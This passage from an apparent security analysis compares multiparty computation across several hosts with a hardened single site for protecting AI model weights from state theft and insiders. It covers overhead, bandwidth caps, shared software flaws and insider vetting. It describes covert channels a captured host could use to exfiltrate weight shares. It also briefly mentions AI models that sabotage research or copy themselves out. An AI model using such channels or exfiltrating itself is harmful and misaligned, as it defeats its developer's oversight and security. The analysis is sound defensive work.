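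Packing also weakens security, because each additional secret on the curve lowers the number of captured hosts the scheme can tolerate. With 63 hosts, going from 12 secrets per curve to 29 cut the time by only 8% and reduced the tolerated number from 20 to three, a trade that a developer worried about states would not make.

The largest model in these measurements is LLaMA-3.1-8B, which took 10.6 seconds for 64 tokens. Of the eight cryptographic protocols for language models that Zhou and colleagues examined, only two had been demonstrated on models with 7 billion parameters or more. A model with a terabyte of weights, at two bytes each, has 500 billion parameters, about 60 times as many as LLaMA-3.1-8B, so any claim about frontier models relies on extrapolation.

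### Distance, energy and price

Huang and colleagues ran both hosts on one machine and calculated the network time from the number and size of the messages. On a very fast local network, a pass through BERT-Base with function secret sharing took 1.3 seconds once the keys were in place. When they raised only the round-trip time, from 0.02 to 70 milliseconds, the pass took 33 seconds. The difference implies about 450 round trips for a 12-layer model.

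Better equipment cannot remove this delay, because light in optical fibre takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres and back. Hosts that far apart would spend at least 4.5 seconds per pass waiting for each other. If a 100-layer model needed the same number of rounds per layer, it would wait about 38 seconds for every token. Hosts in the same city would avoid most of this delay but would be easier to reach with a single local operation.

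In one test, processing requests in batches of 128 raised throughput 25-fold for function secret sharing and 51-fold for the older method. Each user still waits as long as before, and the preparation soon becomes the bottleneck. With a network delay of 70 milliseconds and bandwidth of one gigabyte per second, function secret sharing handles 0.44 BERT-Base requests per second if the keys are ready, but only 0.042 if the hosts have to wait for new ones. The older method handles 0.14 with preparation included. Function secret sharing can therefore be the slower method in a facility that is busy all day.

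The older method used the least energy in most of the settings that Huang and colleagues compared. On small models, though, processors used up to nearly half of the energy while waiting for messages. Monetary costs followed a different pattern because cloud providers charge by the volume of data transferred. Data transfer was the largest monetary cost of MPC, and with function secret sharing, most of that cost came from delivering keys.

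Their prices allow a rough calculation for GPT-Neo. Ma and colleagues report 65.7 GB of keys for 128 tokens and 3.9 GB of messages in each direction. At $0.02 per gigabyte, sending this data costs $1.47, or about $11.50 per thousand tokens. RAND's 2024 figure for running a model normally was under half a cent per thousand tokens. Transmission alone would cost over 2,000 times as much, even though GPT-Neo is far smaller than any frontier model. At the 850 joules per gigabyte that Huang and colleagues cite for long-distance networks, it would also use about 490 joules per token, as much as their GPU uses in two seconds of heavy work. A developer could send the keys on disks, but a 20-terabyte disk would hold enough keys for only about 39,000 tokens.

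Homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on encrypted data, avoids nearly all this traffic. Huang and colleagues estimate that running BERT-Base this way takes 149 seconds regardless of the network. However, in the systems they tested, the client encrypts only the input. This protects users' data from the host, but the server still holds a complete, readable copy of the weights that a thief could take, so these systems can't replace the split design.

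### Protection against active attackers

In the multiplication example, a state that had captured host C could make it announce 69 instead of 68 in the first step. All the hosts would then use 13 where they should use 12, and the model would calculate with a weight of 43. A passive-security protocol has no check that would reveal the false value.

Such changes could also help an attacker steal weights. An attacker who has captured only one host could alter the input to one layer and watch the model's answers through an ordinary user account. He might learn how that layer responds and, with enough attempts, work out some of its weights.

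A common defence gives every secret a tag, which is the secret multiplied by a key that no single host knows. If the key is 9, the tag for 42 is 378. A host that adds 1 to the 42 must also add 9 to the tag, but it can only guess the key. With a realistic key size it will almost certainly guess wrong, and the other hosts will stop the computation. The hosts must hold and process two shared numbers for every secret, so storage and processing roughly double, even before the hosts check the triples.

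Ma and colleagues point to SHARK, a 2025 system that uses function secret sharing to defend against active attackers, but their own security proof covers only passive ones. Zhang and colleagues note that three- and four-host protocols that resist active attackers have much higher overhead than passive ones, and they leave extending their own protocol to active attackers for future work. The times and traffic above therefore underestimate those of a design meant to resist a state.

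### Can the traffic fit under a bandwidth cap?

GPT-Neo's 3.9 GB of messages for 128 tokens comes to 30.6 MB per token in each direction. A token of English text takes about four bytes, so the hosts exchange several million times as much data as the answer contains.

MPC cannot run at a useful speed under a bandwidth cap that would stop terabytes from leaving. Earlier examples used caps of one megabyte and ten kilobytes per second to slow the theft of a terabyte. The hosts would need 31 seconds to exchange the messages for one GPT-Neo token under the looser cap, and 51 minutes under the tighter one. To process one token per second, they would need a link that can carry a terabyte in about nine hours. A frontier model has more and wider layers, so it would need a faster link. If its traffic were 30 times GPT-Neo's, which is only a guess, that link could carry a terabyte in about 18 minutes.

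The link also breaks the air gap. The SL5 draft bans network connections between enclaves at different facilities, but MPC needs one. That connection must be two-way, so the hosts cannot use data diodes. Each host has to run software that accepts messages from the other, and a flaw in that software would give an intruder a path between them.

However, the messages need not carry any information about the weights. A spy who recorded all the traffic and broke the link's encryption would see only masked values, provided the masks were random and had travelled by another route. If a link carried a whole model between two ordinary sites, breaking its encryption would expose the model. The messages are also very regular. Ma and colleagues fix the number and size of the comparisons in advance, so that the size of a key reveals nothing about the mask. This regularity could also allow a simple hardware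 gateway to reject any message of the wrong length.

But the gateway could not detect a captured host sending pieces of its own share in place of masked values, because both look like random numbers. If a share takes eight bytes per weight, a host's share of GPT-Neo would be about 10 GB, no more than the hosts normally exchange for 340 tokens.

A thief who has captured both hosts can bring the shares together at one of them and needs only one way out. The developer can still cap the outlet through which answers leave each host, which would slow the thief just as it would at a single site. A state could avoid the cap by tapping the link between the hosts, but it would have to break or bypass the encryption devices to read the traffic.

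Substituted messages produce wrong answers, which users would notice if there were many. A patient attacker might replace one message in a thousand, which would get a terabyte out in about a year at one GPT-Neo token per second. Tags would expose the first substitution, so protection against active attackers also partly makes up for the missing cap.

It still leaves some channels open. When hosts prepare their triples without a dealer, as in the protocol that Zhang and colleagues use, each host contributes random numbers. A captured host could contribute encrypted pieces of its share instead, and the other hosts' checks would not catch it. Hosts have far less freedom to do this when there is a dealer, but then the dealer's masks need protection.

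### How overhead becomes a security problem

One pass through BERT-Base takes about 22 billion arithmetic operations. A GPU like the one Huang and colleagues used can perform tens of trillions per second, so with readable weights a pass should take a few milliseconds at most. On shares it took 1.3 seconds, several hundred times longer, even on the fastest local network and with all the keys ready. If the factor were 400, for example, two hosts would each need 40,000 accelerators to match a single site with 100.

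The extra machines enlarge the attack surface and use up money the developer could have spent on defence. Under the equal-budget condition, an overhead this large would leave little or nothing for security at either host. A single site can hide its weights from its own operators with much less overhead. Zhou and colleagues put the overhead of confidential computing on NVIDIA's Hopper chips below 7% for most language-model queries, although the protection can be no stronger than the chip's own security.

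The software adds risk too. Ma and colleagues warn that writing a separate protocol for each function makes subtle arithmetic errors more likely. When Zhang and colleagues reran a protocol published at a leading security conference in 2024, they had to replace a step that leaked private information. Since all the hosts run the same protocol, one such mistake could compromise them all at once.

The greatest danger may come from the developer's own staff, because researchers who wait minutes for an answer will ask for a faster copy for testing, fine-tuning and urgent work. In the earlier illustrative example, a 3.5% risk from one such copy was enough to cancel the benefit of splitting. MPC is therefore much better suited to a model that people use rarely and can wait for than to one that a company relies on every day.

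### Cheaper ways to divide a model

Some designs give up part of the protection to avoid most of the overhead. SLIP, which Refael and colleagues at Microsoft proposed in 2024, divides each matrix of weights between a small trusted machine and a large exposed one. The trusted machine keeps the most sensitive part, and the exposed one does most of the arithmetic. The protocol is meant to stop the exposed machine from working out the hidden part from the messages it receives.

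Anyone who captures the exposed machine can read everything stored on it. Only the part on the trusted machine stays secret, so SLIP has one hard target, as a single site does. That target can be small and simple, which makes it easier to defend than a whole data centre. But a state that breaches it and also has the exposed part can rebuild the model without having to breach several strong hosts.

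Slalom, an older system that Zhou and colleagues describe, hides the user's input rather than the model's weights. A protected processor adds a random mask to the input and sends it to an ordinary GPU. The GPU multiplies the masked input by the weights, and the processor subtracts the mask's effect from the result. Because the GPU needs the weights in readable form, Slalom does not protect them from theft.

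Splitting a network by layers adds the least overhead, because each host only has to send the output of its group of layers to the next host. If that output is 16,384 numbers at two bytes each, it comes to 33 KB per token, roughly a thousandth of GPT-Neo's traffic under MPC. A link capped at one megabyte per second could carry about 30 tokens per second, so layer splitting can work under a cap that makes stealing terabytes slow.

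The saving comes from leaving each host's layers readable, so a thief who captures some hosts can try to retrain the missing part, as in the model completion experiments by Martic and colleagues. If the model has three parts and he captures the hosts with the first and last while the system is running, he can also see exactly what goes into the missing middle and what comes out. He can then train a replacement on those pairs, which may well be easier than retraining from the model's final answers alone.

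## Data on whether separate systems fail separately

In the illustrative probability models, a 3-of-3 split was safer than the hardened site as long as less than about 30% of the risk at each host came from events that compromised all three. Nobody has measured that share for hosts that hold pieces of a model. The closest evidence comes from tests of programs that different people wrote for the same task, and from counts of known security flaws that several operating systems share.

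### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Eckhardt and Lee modelled N-version programming, in which several teams separately write the same program. In 1986, Knight and Leveson published the best-known test of whether such programs fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

Knight and Leveson asked students at two universities, in Virginia and California, to write a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Nine programs came from Virginia and 18 from California. Each had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random cases. Each program got a different set of cases so that the test would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more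 random cases and compared their output with that of a heavily tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, the average failure rate was 0.07%, and the worst program failed in just under 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened in only about 126 cases. Three or more failed together in 704 cases, compared with fewer than one expected under independence.

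When one program failed, a given second program failed with it about 1.8% of the time on average, and two given others both failed with it about 0.16% of the time. Both shares are far below 30%, but pairs varied widely. All 323 failures of one Virginia program coincided with failures of a single California program, while many other pairs never failed together.

About half the faults that Knight and Leveson found appeared in two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group shared several faults with other participants. One possible reason is that some parts of a problem are hard for everybody,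 as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Another is that compilers and tests catch the unusual mistakes but miss the common ones.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. They argued that the experiment's student programmers had worked casually on a small problem with too little testing, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They cited their own experiment with six versions in six programming languages, in which the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

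Knight and Leveson argued in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults does not test independence, because programs can fail on the same input for different reasons. They found no sign that the UCLA group had tested independence. They noted that their own programs failed less often than those in the earlier UCLA studies that had published failure rates.

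A NASA-led group later tested 20 programs from four universities and, according to Knight and Leveson, came to the same conclusion. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) reported the work, and its co-authors included both Knight and one of his critics, John Kelly. This makes it hard to blame the original result on careless students.

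Separate versions still helped a great deal. Knight and Leveson report a failure rate of 0.07% for a single version and 0.004% for three versions with a majority vote, which is about 18 times lower. If the versions had failed independently, the rate would have been several hundred times lower. In the NASA programs, the failure rate fell by a factor of about 30, from 0.6% to 0.02%.

The specification for the six-language experiment ran to 64 pages and prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which left the programmers little room to differ. A developer who wanted a separately written multiparty computation (MPC) program at each host would face the same difficulty, because the hosts must exchange messages in an agreed format at every step. A mistake in the protocol itself would appear in every version, however carefully each team worked.

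### Flaws that operating systems share

Security flaws are more relevant to weight theft than wrong answers about radar data. In *Analysis of operating system diversity for intrusion tolerance*, Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2013) compared all 55 pairs of 11 server operating systems from the BSD, Solaris, Linux and Windows families. They used 2,270 flaws published between 1994 and 2011 in the National Vulnerability Database, NIST's public list of known flaws.

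They made three counts for each pair. The strictest is for a server in a locked room with remote logins disabled and no unnecessary applications, so it includes only flaws that an attacker can use over a network. This count best fits a well-run host that holds a share.

| Pair | Flaws in each | Flaws in both | Share of each system's flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2003 and Windows 2008 | 138 and 56 | 40 | 29% and 71% |
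| OpenBSD and FreeBSD | 62 and 90 | 33 | 53% and 37% |
| Debian and Red Hat | 28 and 69 | 13 | 46% and 19% |
| Solaris and Debian | 108 and 28 | 2 | 2% and 7% |
| OpenBSD and Windows 2003 | 62 and 138 | 2 | 3% and 1% |
| OpenBSD and Debian | 62 and 28 | 0 | 0% |

Systems from the same family share many flaws because they reuse code, while systems from different families share few. The paper's table lists no common flaws for 18 of the 55 pairs. On average across all pairs, about 8% of one system's flaws also affect the other. For groups of three, the average falls to about 0.8%.

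On the strictest count, only seven flaws affected four or more operating systems. Three of them gave a remote attacker control through a privileged account, and another three could only disrupt service, which does not help a thief. Garcia and colleagues conclude that a careful choice of operating systems can avoid most shared flaws. Their selection methods most often produced the set of OpenBSD, Debian, Solaris and Windows 2003.

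That conclusion may be too optimistic for Linux. Gorbenko, Romanovsky and colleagues (2019), in *From Analysing Operating System Vulnerabilities to Designing Multiversion Intrusion-Tolerant Architectures*, point out that the database lists the Linux kernel, the core of the system, as a separate product, so searching only by distribution name misses the kernel's flaws. Gorbenko and colleagues added the kernel flaws for 2012 to 2017, which made up about 40% of the flaws in the three distributions studied. They suspect that Garcia and colleagues overlooked such cases.

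With the kernel included, Ubuntu and Novell's SUSE had 330 flaws in common, about a third of Ubuntu's flaws and 79% of SUSE's. Of these, 85 also affected Red Hat, and that is the relevant number for a 3-of-3 split over the three systems. These 85 flaws made up between 9% and 20% of each system's total. Windows had no flaws in common with any of the other five systems in the study.

Using different releases of one system is a weaker form of diversity. Gorbenko and colleagues report that 76% of the flaws in Windows Server 2016 also affected the 2012 version, and that two versions of Apple's macOS had a 98% overlap. But Garcia and colleagues found no common flaw in 85% of the pairs they formed from Debian and Red Hat releases.

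### What public lists of flaws leave out

The database does not show whether anyone has checked each system an entry names. A flaw listed for two systems may exist in only one, or in others the entry omits. Garcia and colleagues therefore cannot say whether their figures overstate or understate the benefit of diversity. They also assume that one attack works on every system that shares a flaw, although the attacker may have to adapt it to each.

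Researchers also look harder at popular software, so a little-used system may appear to have few flaws, and few in common with others, because hardly anyone has searched it. The list omits every flaw that a state has found and kept secret. Those flaws matter most here, since critical hosts will presumably have patched the published ones.

All these figures cover only operating systems, and none goes past 2017. There appears to be no comparable public count of flaws across cloud platforms, processors for confidential computing or AI accelerators. This gap is serious because hosts that run a model on shares are likely to use much of the same equipment, even if their operating systems differ.

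One widely used program can undo the benefit of running different operating systems. Garcia and colleagues describe a flaw in BIND, software that looks up internet addresses, that affected five operating systems from the Linux and Windows families. They advise against running the same server software everywhere. Installing the same multi-party computation (MPC) program at every host would create the same risk.

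### An attacker who looks for the common flaw

Random tests and lists of published flaws show how often systems fail together by chance, so they are likely to understate the risk from a state that searches for a shared flaw.

The radar experiment gives a rough idea of how much it can matter whether inputs are random or chosen by an attacker. When one program failed on a random case, a given other program had only about a 1.8% chance of failing on it too. But 36 of the 162 possible pairs of a Virginia program and a California program, or 22%, failed together on at least one of the million cases. For those pairs, an attacker who could choose the input and needed only one that defeated both programs would have found it. A search beyond those million cases might have found more such pairs.

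An attacker who knows many flaws is more likely to have one that works at all three hosts. Suppose 1% of the flaws in one host's software also exist at the other two. An attacker who knows one flaw then has a 1% chance that it works at all three. With 50 flaws, the number RAND uses for a very capable attacker, the chance that at least one works at all three is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. If 5% of the flaws were shared, the chance would be about 92%.

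These percentages do not measure *c*, the probability that one event compromises all the hosts. They may overstate it, because an operating system flaw is rarely enough to steal the weights, and each host's other security layers may stop the intruder. If those layers differ between hosts, a shared flaw may lead to a breach at only one of them. The probability of a common event also cannot exceed the total risk at any one host. But the percentages may also understate *c*, because software counts omit shared suppliers, contractors and staff, which can only add to the risk.

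### How AI changes the estimate

Automated tools for finding flaws can give an attacker more flaws to use. With a common share of 1%, an attacker with five flaws has about a 5% chance that one works at all three hosts, compared with 39% for an attacker with 50, even though the hosts are equally alike in both cases. The value of *c* therefore depends on how much searching the attacker can do, and an estimate made a few years ago could now be much too low.

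The effect of cheaper attacks on the comparison with a single site is less clear. In the earlier budget example, breaching three ordinary hosts cost $160 million, including $30 million specific to each host, and breaching the hardened site cost $200 million. If AI halved all these costs, the split design would still cost 80% as much to breach as the hardened site. If AI cut only the cost specific to each host, to $10 million, breaching the split design would cost $100 million, and the third host would account for only $10 million of that.

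Something like the second case seems more likely to me than an even fall in costs if the hardened site relies on isolation, guards and hardware limits on outgoing data, because better software analysis does not directly defeat those. It would weaken an ordinary host more if that host relies mainly on its software. I infer this from the kinds of defence each design uses, and the overlap data cannot confirm it.

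Defenders can use the same tools. If three hosts share a flaw, three security teams have a chance to find it, and a single repair can remove it everywhere. If defenders found and fixed nine in ten of the attacker's 50 flaws before he used them, he would have five left, and his chance of holding one that works on every host would fall back to about 5%. Faster repair also helps hosts that have nothing in common. Garcia and colleagues note that an attacker who needs a different flaw for each system may lose the first to a repair before he finds the last.

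Flaws can take months to repair after they are disclosed. Gorbenko and colleagues estimated that Windows repairs came an average of 127 days after disclosure for the most severe flaws and 128 days for the least severe, though their method slightly overstates the delay. If AI speeds up discovery while suppliers and hosts still take months to issue and install repairs, attackers gain more than defenders.

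Automated testing could also leave the hosts sharing a higher proportion of their flaws. Knight and Leveson cite a study by Shimeall and Leveson in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused coincident failures. Suppose each host has 100 flaws, two of which are shared by every host. A tool removes one of the shared flaws and 90 of the other 98, leaving nine, so the shared proportion rises from 2% to 11%. Each host is safer, and so is the split as a whole, but each additional host now adds less protection.

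AI may also make it cheaper to give each host its own independently written MPC software. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) observes that cost was a major obstacle to writing several versions of a program, and that people have begun to experiment with many versions now that language models have made programming much cheaper. But in Knight and Leveson's experiment, programmers at universities 3,000 miles apart made the same mistakes, and there is little reason to assume that repeated attempts by one language model will avoid this problem. A developer would need to test the versions together, as Knight and Leveson did, and look for inputs that defeat all of them.

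### The range the data allow

For three systems at once, the common share is about 0.16% in the radar experiment, 0.8% on average across the 11 operating systems, and 9% to 20% for the three Linux distributions. All of these are below the illustrative break-even of 30%, but none reflects an attacker who searches for common flaws. In the radar experiment, letting the attacker choose the input raised the figure for two programs about twelvefold, from 1.8% to 22%. Nobody knows the factor for real hosts, but if it were also twelve, 0.8% would become about 10%, and even the lowest Linux figure would reach the maximum of 100%.

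More experiments of the same kind would probably not settle whether separate systems fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independent failures when the required reliability is extremely high, and that subjective arguments are too weak to replace them. The data favour hosts from different software families over hosts that run variants of one system. But they don't support a specific estimate of the common-cause share for a state attacker, or a range narrow enough to choose between splitting the weights and keeping them at one site.

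## Insiders at one site and at several

A state can also bribe, threaten or plant an employee at a host, a risk that counts of shared software flaws leave out. Under *n*-of-*n* sharing, a corrupt employee at one host can steal only that host's share. But three hosts employ more people than one site, and any of those employees could sabotage the service or help an outside attacker.

### One person in a thousand

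Suppose each employee has a 0.1% chance per year of starting to work for a foreign state. Nobody has measured this rate for AI developers, so it and the results below are illustrative. If a single site has thirty people who could each steal the weights alone, the chance that at least one of them starts working for a foreign state in a given year is 1 − 0.999³⁰, or 3.0%.

Under a 3-of-3 split with thirty people at each host, the state needs a recruit at every host. If people turn independently, the chance of that is about 0.003%. However, the chance that at least one of the ninety turns is 1 − 0.999⁹⁰, or 8.6%. That person can't steal the model but can halt it by shutting down their host. Splitting therefore cuts the risk of insider theft about a thousandfold but nearly triples the risk of having an insider who could do damage.

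An insider at one host can also give his share to an outside attacker. In the earlier models, the state had a 0.10 chance of breaching the single site and a 0.30 chance at each host. If those figures cover only outside attacks over one year, adding the insiders raises the risk of theft from 0.10 to 0.127 at the single site and from 0.027 to 0.033 for the split weights. A state that already has one share has a 0.09 chance of getting the other two from outside.

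Some employees can compromise every host. A release engineer, who prepares and installs new software, could put a back door into the MPC program that all three hosts run. If ten people can each do this alone, the risk of theft is back to about 1%.

A single site can also require several people to act together. The table compares these arrangements in two cases. In the first, each person has a 0.1% chance of turning each year, independently of the others. In the second, a state runs a recruitment campaign in one year out of ten. Each person has a 1% chance of turning in a campaign year and no chance in other years, so the average rate is the same in both cases.

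| Who must turn for the state to get the weights | Independent | Occasional campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Single site: any one of 30 | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| Single site: any two of 30 | 0.043% | 0.36% |
| Single site: any three of 30 | 0.0004% | 0.033% |
| 3-of-3 split: one of 30 at each host | 0.003% | 0.18% |
| Same split, or any one of 10 people who reach every host | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| Same split, or any two of those 10 | 0.007% | 0.22% |

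A perfectly enforced three-person rule at the single site beats the split in both columns. Thirty people form 4,060 groups of three, while three hosts with thirty people each allow 27,000 combinations of one person from each host. With only ten people at each host, there would be 1,000 combinations, and the split would do better. But MPC needs many more machines than ordinary computing, so its hosts are unlikely to manage with a third of the staff.

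### Recruits who never meet

RAND points out that a recruiter can hide whom he works for by posing as someone else, and can choose a story that fits the employee's beliefs. An employee who thinks his company is too secretive might hear about a plan to make it more open, and one who worries about the pace of AI might hear about a plan to slow it down. A recruiter can also ask for a small favour, such as copying one file, and then threaten to expose the employee unless he continues.

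Recruits at separate hosts don't need to conspire, because a state can tell each one a different story, collect the three shares and combine them itself. This weakens one apparent advantage of separate hosts, that their employees don't know one another and so can hardly conspire. Under a two-person rule at one site, the two recruits usually have to take part in the same operation, so the state must coordinate them.

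Recruits at different hosts can also act years apart. Ana Montes, one of RAND's examples, spied for Cuba inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade. If recruits stay in place undetected for five years, the chance that all three hosts have at least one is 0.27%, compared with 1.0% for two recruits at the single site. The split is still safer on these figures, but its advantage over the two-person rule shrinks from about sixteenfold to less than fourfold. Share refresh doesn't help much against recruits who keep their jobs.

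### Sagan's argument about guards

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US authorities rushed more security forces to nuclear facilities, and experts urged Congress to add guards and patrols. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that additional guards could make the facilities less secure through common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation.

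Common-mode error is the common-cause problem from the probability models, except that the backup itself may also cause the failure. An added guard, for example, may be the insider. At a single site where each person can steal the weights alone, going from thirty people to sixty raises the illustrative risk from 3.0% to 5.8%. Adding an employee at a host that holds one share of the weights raises the risk of theft much less, because he needs accomplices at the other hosts. Sagan's argument applies in full to sabotage of the split weights, and it applies to theft by anyone whose work reaches every host.

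Thiergart and colleagues count AI models that sabotage research or copy themselves out as a kind of insider, though their draft does not yet contain measures specifically against them. If three hosts let the same model administer their machines, that model would have as much reach as the release engineers.

People take less care when they believe that others are watching too, a problem known as social shirking. A host's managers might postpone an audit because their share is worthless without the other two, and the managers at the other hosts might reason the same way. In the earlier model with independent breaches, the split lost its advantage once each host's risk rose from 0.30 to about 0.46, so moderate neglect at all three would be enough to erase it. Contracts and outside inspections could limit this neglect, but a single site has the advantage that nobody there can assume another company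 will stop the thief. People there can still shirk, for instance when the second person under a two-person rule approves whatever the first asks for.

Either design may lead to overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel safer. A developer who trusts the split might choose cheaper hosts or keep the training copy longer. RAND notes that a large part of insider risk comes from people without bad intentions. An engineer who gathers all three shares on one machine to find a bug has recreated the whole copy. The owners of a hardened site might likewise let more people work inside it because they trust its defenses.

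The published replies mostly support Sagan. *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) agrees with his reasons and adds that both experts and amateurs often weaken the systems they try to protect. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including common-mode error. Because the simulation was built on those hypotheses, it shows that the mechanisms can work as he described, but not how often they do among real guards.

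Arms Control Wonk (2009) warned that Pakistan could create the same problem by setting up a second nuclear arsenal outside its normal depots. But a second arsenal contains complete weapons, so it is more like a second whole copy of the weights than a host that holds only one share.

### How many people need access

A single site can lower its insider risk by giving fewer people access. RAND's SL3 list allows at most 100 people to run any code on the weights under a cap on output, at most 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 to make copies. Nobody has permanent access, and outside service companies have no access.

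RAND's experts disagreed about whether such limits are strict enough. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless developers drastically cut the number of people with access, for example to the low tens. Others considered such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

At the illustrative rate of 0.1%, if 100 people could each steal the weights alone, the chance that at least one would turn is 9.5%. Cutting the number to 20 would lower that chance to 2.0%. A two-person rule would let all 100 keep their access, and theft would then require at least two of them to turn, which has a 0.46% chance. Whether the rule is better than cutting access depends on whether the developer can enforce it. The experts who want only a few people to have access would presumably find a split design hard to accept, since it needs a small trusted group at every host.

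RAND expects restricted interfaces to ease the dispute, because they let people use the weights without being able to copy them. For ordinary use, the interface accepts text and returns text. For fine-tuning, trusted researchers can send inputs through the model and send corrections back. The interface has to be very restrictive, because someone could copy all the weights by repeatedly calling a function that returns one at a time. An engineer could also extract the weights if the interface let researchers choose their own formula for scoring the model's output. RAND adds that popular tools for debugging models and studying their internal workings give full access, so a developer would have to replace them or confine them to an isolated room.

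These interfaces protect the weights from researchers, but an administrator who controls the machine underneath may be able to read its memory. Secret sharing protects against that administrator because his host's memory contains only a share. Restricted interfaces are still needed, though, because hosts running MPC compute any function they have agreed to. If an authorised researcher gets them to approve one that outputs the weights, they will reconstruct the model for him. To prevent this, each host would have to check new functions itself instead of relying on the developer's approval.

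### What private vetting can do

Thiergart and colleagues assign every job to one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary company access to custody of the weights. All employees complete a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances, and investigators check it against sources that private companies may lawfully use. At the two highest levels, they also interview employees and their references. From the third level up, employees must report foreign contacts and accept limits on outside jobs. From the fourth, they must also give notice of travel, and the fifth adds restrictions that continue after they leave.

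The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Both intervals are longer than the six months RAND recommends at SL3 for people with access to the weights, although the SL5 draft adds continuous monitoring that becomes more intensive at each level.

The draft calls private vetting "inherently limited" and lists as its first open question whether such vetting can suffice for SL5 without government help. It also leaves open how to screen non-US citizens to an equivalent standard and how much monitoring the law allows in states such as California and Illinois. Hosts in several countries would face more of these problems than a single site would.

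Just Security reports that the US president told the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies in a 2026 memorandum to partner with willing AI companies. The memorandum listed "assisting with personnel vetting" as one form of support. This might make vetting more thorough, but the Montes case shows that a spy can go undetected for years even inside an intelligence service.

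The quality of vetting affects the split design most. If better vetting halved the rate at which people turn, the risk of theft would fall by half where one person is enough, by three quarters under a two-person rule and by seven eighths under a 3-of-3 split. If the hosts could not find ninety suitable people and the rate doubled to 0.2%, the split's risk of theft would rise eightfold to about 0.02%, and the chance that at least one of them turns would reach 16.5%.

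### The Linwei Ding case

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on the infrastructure of its AI supercomputers. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors said he uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account from May 2022 to May 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before leaving the company, he downloaded them to his own computer. The number of files was given as more than 1,000 in a 2025 indictment, while Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports a figure of more than 500 from the trial. Prosecutors also said he hid from Google his links to two Chinese companies, one of which he had founded.

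A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August, a federal judge threw out part of the conviction because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The trade secret convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October, the US sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

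The case is weak evidence about state theft of weights. Ding took information about chips, networks and the software that coordinates them, which neither design would have protected, and the court did not find that he had worked for a state. The case does show that one employee could move confidential files out of a leading AI company for almost a year. The reporting duties in the SL5 draft would have covered his foreign contacts and second job, but they depend partly on an employee's honesty. The law also adds little deterrence. NDTV Profit reports that the standard sentencing range for the remaining convictions is zero to six months, a small penalty compared with what a state could offer.

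Prosecutors said that while Ding was in China promoting his company, an intern used his identification card so that Ding would appear to be at work. A two-person rule that relied only on counting cards at the door would have counted him as present.

### Two people, by procedure or by cryptography

The SL5 draft requires two authorised people to be present at all times in the areas that house the protected network. Anyone below the highest sensitivity level needs a continuous escort. Critical operations on the weights also need approval from two people, at least one of them a custodian at the highest level. The developer can enforce this with an approval system or with cryptographic split knowledge, in which each person has only part of what is needed to authorise the operation.

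An approval system protects less if one insider can bypass it. RAND requires two people to approve changes to sensitive code and stresses that nobody should be able to avoid this by forcing a change through with a command or editing the files directly. Suppose five of the thirty people at a single site are administrators who can override the system. The chance that one of them turns is 0.5%, more than ten times the 0.043% risk that the two-person rule appeared to leave.

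The cryptographic rule is harder for one person to get around, because no administrator can supply the missing part of a split key by changing a setting. RAND generally prefers rules that software enforces to rules that people must remember, and cites the millions of emails mistakenly sent to Mali's .ml domain instead of the US military's .mil.

Cryptography does not protect against two people who agree to steal. NIST, whose catalogue the draft builds on, suggests rotating duties to reduce collusion. But rotation also makes two recruits more likely to end up working together, because thirty people form only 15 fixed pairs, while rotation allows 435. Fixed partners, however, have years to win each other over. If the state does the recruiting, fixed pairs may be safer as long as employees cannot choose their partners.

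Splitting keys also doesn't ensure that the second person understood what he approved, or that nobody was threatening him. A colleague in the room might notice a device someone has plugged in, or a partner acting strangely. RAND cites a US Defense Department report which found that others had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking information out. A developer therefore has good reason to use both kinds of rule.

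The larger weakness of a split key is that it stops protecting the weights once the two people unlock them. At a single site, the complete weights are then in memory, where one administrator may be able to copy them unless confidential computing prevents it. MPC keeps the two-person requirement in force throughout the computation. Against insiders, this is the split design's main technical advantage over a two-person rule.

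That advantage comes more from separate administrators than from separate buildings. A developer could place three groups of machines in one facility, give each its own staff and run MPC between them over short cables. This would avoid the delays of long-distance links and most of the risk of tapping. It would still need far more computing than running the model with unsplit weights, and the three groups would share guards, a building and probably a director.

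## Reported breaches of split secrets and of strong single hosts

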